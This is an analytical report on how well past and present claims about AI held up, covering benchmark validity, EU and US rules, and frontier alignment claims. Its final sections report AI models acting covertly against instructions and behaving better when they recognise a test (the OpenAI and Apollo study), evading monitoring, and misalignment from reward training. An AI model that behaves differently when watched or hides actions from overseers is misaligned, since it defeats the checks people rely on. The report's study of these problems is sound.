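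Of the 378 real mistakes, about 41% would have been obvious to a person who knew the categories. Nearly 14% seemed to come from misleading clues. For example, the program answered "desktop computer" for a picture of a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer. Such shortcuts usually raise a score, because desks often have computers on them, and they cause errors on the test only when the usual pattern doesn't hold.

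In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues deliberately made pictures that broke the pattern, including one of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People still called it a cat, but a standard ImageNet network called it an elephant. When shape and texture pointed to different answers, people went by shape about 96% of the time and the network about 22%.

Tests of language had shortcuts too. In a popular benchmark from 2015, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that a program shown only the second sentence could get 67% right, when guessing would get about a third. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "nobody", which a program could use to identify the answer.

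A program could score high on that benchmark without comparing the two sentences. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after.

### Language models made testing harder

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The ImageNet organisers ended their classification contest in 2017 for this reason. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that nearly half were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be saturated.

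Contamination happens when test questions, or their answers, are in a model's training data. It was easier to avoid with a fixed set of training pictures than with text from across the web. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and would get a share a of the others right, its score is

m + (1 − m) × a

A model that can solve 60% of the problems without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of them, will score 70% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6).

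Researchers can look for contamination by writing new questions. In 2024 a team at Scale AI did this for a well-known test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new version, but the leading models did about as well as before. Memorised answers had inflated some scores but did not explain the general improvement.

Programming tests show a larger effect. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real bug report from a public software project and must fix the code. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) reports that models shown only the bug report could name the faulty file up to 76% of the time for problems in the benchmark, but no more than 53% of the time for projects outside it. The outside projects may have been less familiar for other reasons, but a model that can't see the code should not usually be able to name the file.

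In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench that it had helped create. It had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. Every leading model it tried could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's text for some tasks. Bad tests could therefore lower a model's score while memorization raised it, and nobody could tell from the total how far the two effects cancelled out.

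Even when a model passes a benchmark fairly, the result may not mean what buyers think. In March 2026 METR reported that the software projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Code can therefore pass the tests without being acceptable to the project. METR's finding doesn't show that the models couldn't produce acceptable fixes, because they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

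The broadest evidence on validity is *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half claimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear definition that experts would agree on. Only 16% included statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to support comparisons between models.

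That omission can change the result. On a test of 500 problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. If another model scores 82%, the difference could easily be luck.

The Strategic Plan had already praised NIST's face recognition tests, which limit contamination by using photographs that the institute keeps private. But someone still has to choose test photographs that resemble the ones the system will process in use.

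### What the scores did get right

There is strong evidence that benchmarks showed which of two systems was better. The ImageNet ranking held on a new set of pictures, and Shankar and colleagues found that it also held under their fairer scoring rule. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 networks on 12 other collections of pictures, and those that did better on ImageNet nearly always did better on the others too. A government that wanted to know whether image recognition was improving could trust the fall in the error rate from 26% to 3.5%, even though neither figure measured how often systems would make mistakes in everyday use.

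Trends in scores were also an early sign of abilities that mattered outside the tests. Models improved at competition mathematics before they started to solve famous open problems, and the software tasks they could complete in METR's tests grew longer as companies handed more programming to AI.

A benchmark score can show that AI is improving without showing what level of ability it has reached. "AI has surpassed people" is a claim about level, so it needs a test that covers the whole ability and a fair sample of people, and the task force had neither.

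### Do people and AI do better together?

In the Strategic Plan's lymph node figures, the best AI system in a contest had an error rate of 7.5%, a pathologist 3.5% and the two together 0.5%. These rates are not the percentages of images misread, though they too are easy to take as simple measurements.

The winning team had reported the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen image without it. The program's AUC was 0.925, the pathologist's was 0.966 and the combination's was 0.995. Subtracting each from 1 gives the figures in the Strategic Plan, apart from rounding.

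The final version of the test had 49 images with cancer and 80 without, which makes 3,920 pairs of one image with cancer and one without. An AUC of 0.925 means about 294 of those pairs had the image without cancer ranked higher. If a single cancer image ranked below all 80 images without cancer, it would add 80 wrong pairs, or about 2 percentage points. The difference between 3.5% and 0.5% could depend on very few images.

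The pathologist was also atypical, having spent about 30 hours on the images, according to the organisers' full results, published in 2017. Eleven other pathologists, working at a more realistic pace of about two hours for the whole set, had an average AUC of 0.81. The best program had improved to 0.994 by then. The Strategic Plan had made the program look worse than a pathologist, although the program was already better than pathologists working under normal time pressure.

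The researchers got the 0.5% by combining the AI system's answers with those of a pathologist who had assessed the images without AI, so the figure doesn't show how well a person performs when working with AI. A person who sees an AI system's answer has to decide when to believe it, which is harder.

Suppose an AI system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 2% of the time. They disagree on the other 26%, where the AI is right in 18 cases out of 26 and the person in 8. If the person settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair gets 72 + 13 = 85% right, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person has to pick the right side in more than 69% of the disagreements.

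In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. By that measure, the pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were more promising in creative ones.

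In a 2018 experiment, six pathologists examined 70 images of lymph nodes with and without help from a Google program. With help, they found 91% of the small tumours instead of 83%, and took about half the time. This is a real benefit, but far smaller than the 85% reduction in errors that the Strategic Plan's figures implied.

The best evidence from routine medicine comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening in which AI selected the scans that needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Results published in 2025 showed that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. In 2026 the researchers reported that cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). The AI helped partly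 because the hospital had changed which scans got a second reader, and a test of the program alone could not have measured the effect of that change.

Other teams of people and AI have done worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, against 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. In a study of 1,298 members of the British public, published in 2026, language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of medical scenarios. People who asked the same models for help identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources. The participants often left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a medical exam would not test whether they do.

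| Subject | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Benchmarks provide objective data on AI's progress (Strategic Plan and NIST) | Partly held: sound for rankings and trends, unreliable for levels of ability |
| Measurement | Existing benchmarks are limited because each covers one domain (Strategic Plan and NIST) | Held, then overtaken |
| Measurement | The ability to measure an AI system's trustworthiness is limited (NIST) | Held |
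| Human parity | AI surpassed people at image recognition in 2015 (Strategic Plan) | Partly held: true of one person on one test, wrong for image recognition in general |
| Human parity | Machines have surpassed people in some aspects of image recognition (White House report) | Held |
| People with AI | Combining AI with a pathologist cuts the error rate from 3.5% to 0.5% (Strategic Plan) | Partly held: AI can help pathologists, but the figures do not measure people working with it |

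## Which of these claims were written into law?

In the United States, most of the period's technical claims led to research programmes rather than rules. The National Science and Technology Council wrote in the introduction to its 2019 Strategic Plan that the plan deliberately made no recommendations on regulation. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or score borrowers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), which amends the Act, describes the risks behind those duties as "inherent to AI systems". It lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. American officials and their advisers had written about most of these risks about a decade earlier.

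The laws seldom come directly from the reports. The AI Act's preamble does cite the 2019 guidelines by the European Commission's expert group, but the EU adopted its data protection law in April 2016, before any of the American reports came out. The rules and the reports share a set of assumptions about the technology, and some rules work only if those assumptions are true.

### Three editions of one passage

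In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council kept its 2016 passage on explainability, including the claim about accuracy that Cynthia Rudin had disputed the year before. It added a warning that as AI systems became more complex, it might get harder to explain their decisions well enough to justify users' trust.

The next edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), took a different approach:

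| | 2016 and 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main location | Chapter on safety and security | Chapter on ethics, law and society |
| The problem | Deep learning is opaque to users | Deep learning is hard to explain and audit, and users must also be able to make sense of the explanation |
| Effect on accuracy | Techniques with built-in explanations are "generally less accurate" | "Trade-offs between interpretability and accuracy" are an open question |
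| What the council wanted | Systems "intrinsically capable of explaining the reasons for their results" | Better explanations, and an answer to how much testing is enough for systems that are "not fully explainable" |

The 2023 edition was more accurate about the trade-off. The council also cited research showing that people overestimate how well others understand them, so a correct explanation can still fail. But it now expected people to deploy systems that nobody could fully explain, a retreat from its earlier demand. No edition bound anyone outside the government, and the council could change its position by publishing a new one.

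### What people in Europe can ask to have explained

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as refusing a loan. People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

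The EU's Court of Justice gave its main answer in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand them. If the agency thought the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much the customer could see.

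The court suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a program accepts anyone who scores at least 500, and

score = 200 + 10 × years at current address + income in euros ÷ 100

An applicant who earns €26,000 and moved in two years ago scores 200 + 20 + 260 = 480. The company can explain that two more years at the address, or another €2,000 of income, would have been enough. If the program is a deep network, the company can't work this out from a formula, but it can run the network again with different figures until the answer changes. The resulting explanation is true even if nobody understands the network's parameters, but it is incomplete, because many other changes might have reversed the decision and the company chooses which to mention.

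This right therefore applies whether or not deep networks are opaque, so a company can't use opacity as an excuse. The words "actually applied" also rule out explanations that are merely plausible, such as those language models can give for their own answers. A company can't easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, because the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

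The AI Act adds two weaker requirements. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but it requires features that help explain the output only "where applicable". Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It reaches further than the GDPR because it also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. However, a bank might satisfy it without explaining how the program reached its score. People may have to wait until December 2027 to use this right, because the 2026 amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

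### How good must the data be?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, required the data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Hardly any large dataset could meet that standard. ImageNet, for example, contains wrong labels. Article 10 of the final text requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Developers can meet this version, but it is harder to enforce because someone has to decide how representative the data must be.

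Article 10 also deals indirectly with what a program learns to predict. Better cost data would not have fixed the American healthcare program that used medical costs as a measure of illness. The article requires developers to document their design choices and their assumptions about what the data measure, and to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and try to correct them. The program's manufacturer would have had to record this use of cost, which would have given an inspector an obvious place to start. But the article doesn't ban training a program to predict the wrong thing, and a developer can record a bad assumption without noticing that it is wrong.

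Lawmakers also left open which definition of fairness a developer should use. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged in 2023 that some well-known definitions of bias conflict. A European standard on bias is supposed to help. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the draft covers bias that a system's developer or user does not want, judged by their own specification. If the final standard relies heavily on that test, companies will have a large say in what counts as bias.

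To find out whether a program works less well for an ethnic group, a developer usually needs to know which people in the data belong to that group, but European law restricts the use of such information. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's 2026 amendments extended this exception to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, wouldn't work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Checking for bias is optional for these newly included groups.

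Another difficulty is that Article 10 regulates "training, validation and testing data sets", the three-part division that developers used in 2016. A company can now build a program for screening job applications by writing instructions for a general language model. The company may have no training data of its own, and it is unclear what it would mean for text from across the web to be "complete" for hiring. The Act requires most suppliers of such models to agree in writing to give the company the information and technical access it needs to comply. This access may help the company test for bias, but it can't make the original text representative of job applicants.

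Article 10 therefore depends partly on the claim that better data make AI fairer. It should help when a system performs badly for a group because that group is missing from the data. Only the duties to document assumptions and look for bias are likely to help when the problem comes from the choice of what the system is trained to predict.

### Accuracy, robustness and missing standards

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires developers to declare their systems' accuracy and the measure they used. The article gives no figures, and the choice of measure can matter a great deal. If 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case.

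The Act relies on technical standards to fill this gap. The European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them and publishes references to the ones it accepts. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a system that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their systems meet the Act's requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the subjects of the requested standards.

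The standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work, so a company can follow it even if no one has settled how to measure an AI system's robustness.

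| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | In effect |
| Quality of datasets | 10 | In development |
| Bias | 10 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | No general standard in effect |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

In December 2025, ETUC expected a draft of the accuracy and robustness standard, numbered 18229-2, to go out for public comment in February 2026. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list of major projects, gave that number to a standard on transparency. The list includes a project on evaluating computer vision but no general standard on accuracy and robustness. This doesn't prove that the drafters dropped the subject, since they may have moved it elsewhere.

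ETUC reported that Commission officials blamed the delays mainly on a shortage of technical expertise. Another possible reason is that the science wasn't ready for standards on trustworthiness, as NIST warned in 2019 it might not be. The unfinished standards on data, bias and cybersecurity fit that explanation, but standards on keeping logs were also late, and those don't require new science. Both explanations are probably partly right.

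In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should apply only once standards and other support were available, with final dates in case they never were. The legislators instead chose fixed dates, as A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
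| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's version would have tied the rules more closely to what people could measure, but it would also have let companies that help write standards delay their own obligations. Fixed dates avoid that problem, though the duties may now begin before the standards are ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argued that they mainly bought time. That is fair for Article 15, because a later date doesn't define the appropriate level of robustness.

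Article 15 is the European rule that depends most on AI being measurable. It also tells the Commission to encourage new benchmarks, which suggests that lawmakers knew the methods were immature. Companies may also mistake legal compliance for proof of safety. Under the 2026 amendments, some systems that meet the EU's general cybersecurity law count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Those requirements cover inputs designed to fool a model, and researchers still have no complete defence against such inputs.

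### Testing autonomous weapons

The clearest American example of a technical assumption in a rule is Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in November 2012, before the reports. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as well as rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic tests. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use.

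The directive assumes that this process can show that a weapon will work as intended. The 2012 text also assumed that the weapon's software had distinct operating states. After a software change, testers had to look for new states and for changes in the "state transition matrix", a table showing which state can follow which. For a weapon with four states (waiting, searching, tracking and firing), the table has 16 entries (4 × 4), and engineers can check them all.

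Engineers can retrain the deep network that recognises targets without changing any of that table's 16 entries, because the weapon still moves from searching to tracking when the network finds a target. But different pictures may now count as targets, including some that the old network correctly ignored. Testers could find those pictures only by testing the network itself.

The directive's stated aim is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, so it depends on testing being good enough, but not perfect. JASON doubted that deep networks could be tested well enough. The officials who approve a weapon have to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable.

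### Can the rules change with the evidence?

The GDPR's wording on explanations is broad enough for courts to apply it to new methods. If researchers find a reliable way to show why a network made a decision, a court could expect companies to use it without a change in the law. But courts have to wait for a suitable case, and the ruling on credit checks came almost seven years after the law took effect.

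Changing the text of Articles 10 and 15 takes new legislation, but that can be fairly quick. The 2026 amendments took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate it regularly. Words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" leave much of the detail to standards, which experts can revise without changing the law. Relying on standards is a sensible way to regulate a technology that changes quickly, provided the revisions happen and reflect the evidence.

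To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft with enough support after public comment could skip the final vote, and that experts would deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Companies could therefore gain legal protection by following a first version with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The drafting is also confidential, which makes it hard for outside researchers to check the technical assumptions. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

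The Defense Department can revise its directive without asking Congress, and did so in January 2023, when it added a requirement to follow its ethical principles for AI. This makes the testing rules easy to tighten when new weaknesses are found, but just as easy to relax.

| Rule | Does it depend on the technical claim? | Main way to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | No: it applies whether or not deep networks are opaque | Court rulings |
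| AI Act, Article 10, on data | Partly: better data must reduce bias for its quality requirements to work | Standards, then legislation |
| AI Act, Article 15, on accuracy and robustness | Yes: someone must be able to measure them | Standards, then legislation |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Yes: tests must give a good idea of how a weapon will behave | A decision by the Defense Department |

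## What are policymakers told about alignment now?

In 2016, governments learned about the limits of AI mostly from researchers. They now learn much of this from the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The subject has also shifted from accuracy towards alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

### How technical claims reach governments

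Policymakers learn about alignment mainly from the companies' own safety documents. Many developers have published a safety framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities, behaviour and risks.

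Some governments now require such documents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, over 300 times as many as GPT-3. The largest developers must publish a framework, review it at least once a year and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. In Europe, companies can meet some of their duties under the AI Act by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a framework, along with a report on each of their most capable models, and let outside evaluators test those models, with some exceptions.

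The US federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: checks on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that reviews those checks, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

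Governments also have their own advisers and testers. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. The International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025, summarises research for governments without recommending policies. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and about 100 experts contributed.

In early 2025 the White House again asked for public comments, this time on a new AI plan, and received more than 10,000, compared with 161 in 2016. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, proposed that federal agencies evaluate frontier models, which it said "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" (Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*).

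### Who holds the evidence?

Only one of JASON's seventeen briefers came from a company, and the government reports of the time relied heavily on published papers. A sceptical official could have asked any university specialist to check those papers. Much of the evidence about frontier models is now held by the companies that develop them, and outsiders see only the parts of it that the companies agree to share.

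METR's work with Anthropic shows how this works in practice. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, it relied mainly on background about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted its summary without payment, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In its deeper study of AI research at Anthropic, METR had to leave out much of its best evidence.

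These arrangements have produced better evidence than officials had in 2016, when JASON took its image recognition figures from a magazine and attached them to the wrong task. METR has since questioned a company's staff about an unreleased model. But few people can now check a claim independently, and those who can usually need the company's permission, so companies' precision in stating their claims matters more.

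The older claims had four recurring faults:

- The writer stated a present limit as permanent, as JASON did when it called understanding a deep network impossible.
- The writer took a measurement for the thing it was meant to measure, as the Strategic Plan did with one person's score on ImageNet.
- The writer offered a remedy before anyone had tested it, as with public datasets to cure bias.
- The writer reported a consensus without its spread, as the White House report did for general AI.

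The five claims below come from the present debate and vary widely in how many of these faults they have.

### "Poorly understood"

The White House wrote in the Action Plan, "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). It added that experts know roughly how language models work but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which can make a system's behaviour hard to predict.

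This description is much more careful than JASON's. It specifies a time ("today") and the systems it covers, and "often" allows for exceptions, such as the circuits that researchers have traced for single prompts. The White House then called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, without promising that it would succeed.

The word "poorly" makes the statement hard to test. Researchers can now identify the main function of many neurons but still can't predict what a large model will do in a new situation, so people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the statement remains true. A stronger version would name a task, such as predicting from a model's internals whether it will break a rule in a situation nobody has tested.

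### Below the risk threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its higher threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns help with novel weapons. This is also a description, but it depends on a choice of test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted the results of an exercise in which participants used the model on one of two problems, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths:

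| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score for feasibility that any report had received | 3 out of 10 |
| Estimated time to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 |

The model saved people a lot of time, but nobody using it produced a plan that graders thought likely to work. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but asked what result would have put it above. He expects some future model to make a sudden leap and isn't convinced that this kind of test would catch it in advance.

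His first complaint is the more serious one for a government. If a company doesn't say beforehand which score counts as crossing a threshold, officials can't tell a careful judgement from a convenient one. To say that a model is below a threshold, the company also needs an upper limit on what the model can do, which is difficult to establish. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit because the tasks weren't hard enough.

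Such claims are easy to misunderstand. An official who read only one of Anthropic's two statements about its threshold for AI research, for example, would have come away with the wrong idea. The threshold is met when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for investors, the company said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explained that both statements could be true, because the system card was about one model while the prospectus relied on the company's overall progress and the models it expected to build.

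Outside reviewers also had doubts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2 as crossing the research threshold. Anthropic had updated both the research threshold and the one for novel weapons by August, so readers need the date of the policy to interpret a claim that a model is "below the threshold".

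### A limit based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's perplexity figures on 22 November and argued that AI developers should use this measure of text prediction in shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to exceed certain limits until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers would loosen as safety methods improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding, in a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They called perplexity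 their "closest approximation of model IQ", but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The proposal combines a policy inference with a remedy, and it risks mistaking a measurement for the ability itself. Perplexity covers only pretraining, not the later training with rewards that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came from later training, or from teaching models to reason at length.

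Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the scaling laws in 2020, made the same objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called a model's next-word error an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures behind the first drawback. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than o3, also from OpenAI, so a limit on the error would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored only 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, against 149 for o3.

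The second drawback Kaplan gives is that companies could easily cheat. For example, a company could make its model give half of its probability to a nonsense token at every step. This would halve the probability of every real word and so double the perplexity, but the model would be just as capable if the company's software ignored the nonsense token. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example, a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives the words with that letter a probability of zero.

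Even honest companies can get figures that aren't comparable. If a model treats a long word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, the perplexity for that word is 16. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, it has predicted the word equally well (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16), but its perplexity is only 4. Measuring the error per character of text fixes this particular problem, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test.

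The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into training with rewards, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

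Nobody has tried such a limit, but Pachocki listed several of these problems himself, including the neglect of later training, and proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Larsen and colleagues support the idea, though they worry that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force, and that a company that broke it could then use all of them at once. They think even an imperfect standard would gain time and that developers could improve it later.

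The proposal lacks a reason for choosing any particular number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, wrote about OpenAI's graph that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where". Officials could enforce a limit without knowing what a model just below it could do.

### Training that makes models safe

Companies have an obvious interest in telling governments that their training works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this claim very cautiously. It says it is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of the models it covers produced "unknown pervasive misalignment", meaning harmful tendencies that nobody has noticed and that would affect a model's behaviour in most situations. This judgement is about particular models, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that any model trained the same way will be safe.

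The claim is one of four arguments for a stronger conclusion, that severe misalignment of this kind is "very unlikely". The other three draw on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, and tests of the models' alignment. The combined strength of these modest arguments depends on how independent they are. Suppose an official starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument divides those odds by three. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 324, a chance of about 0.3%. If all four would fail for the same reason, together they may be little stronger than one, which would leave odds of about 1 to 12, a chance of about 8%.

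One possible shared reason is that models recognise tests and behave better than usual during them. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its assessment. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had the same problem in 2025 when they trained models not to act covertly against instructions. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that recognising a test itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

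Both companies tested their methods and reported the problems, so they largely avoided offering an untested remedy. Readers may still mistake a test score for proof of safety, especially when the document is summarised for a minister.

### "Cannot be solved in time"

MIRI, which in 2016 called the White House's advice on general AI reasonable, is now among the most pessimistic voices. It said in 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt to frontier AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques".

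Despite the claim's strong wording, Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment with enough time, so they haven't stated a present limit as permanent. The words "in time" make the claim a forecast about two dates, when superintelligence arrives and when researchers learn to align it. If the research needs ten more years and there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives sooner, the chance of solving alignment in time is 40%, and a treaty that delayed superintelligence would raise it. The forecast assumes that governments don't act, and Yudkowsky and Soares want them to.

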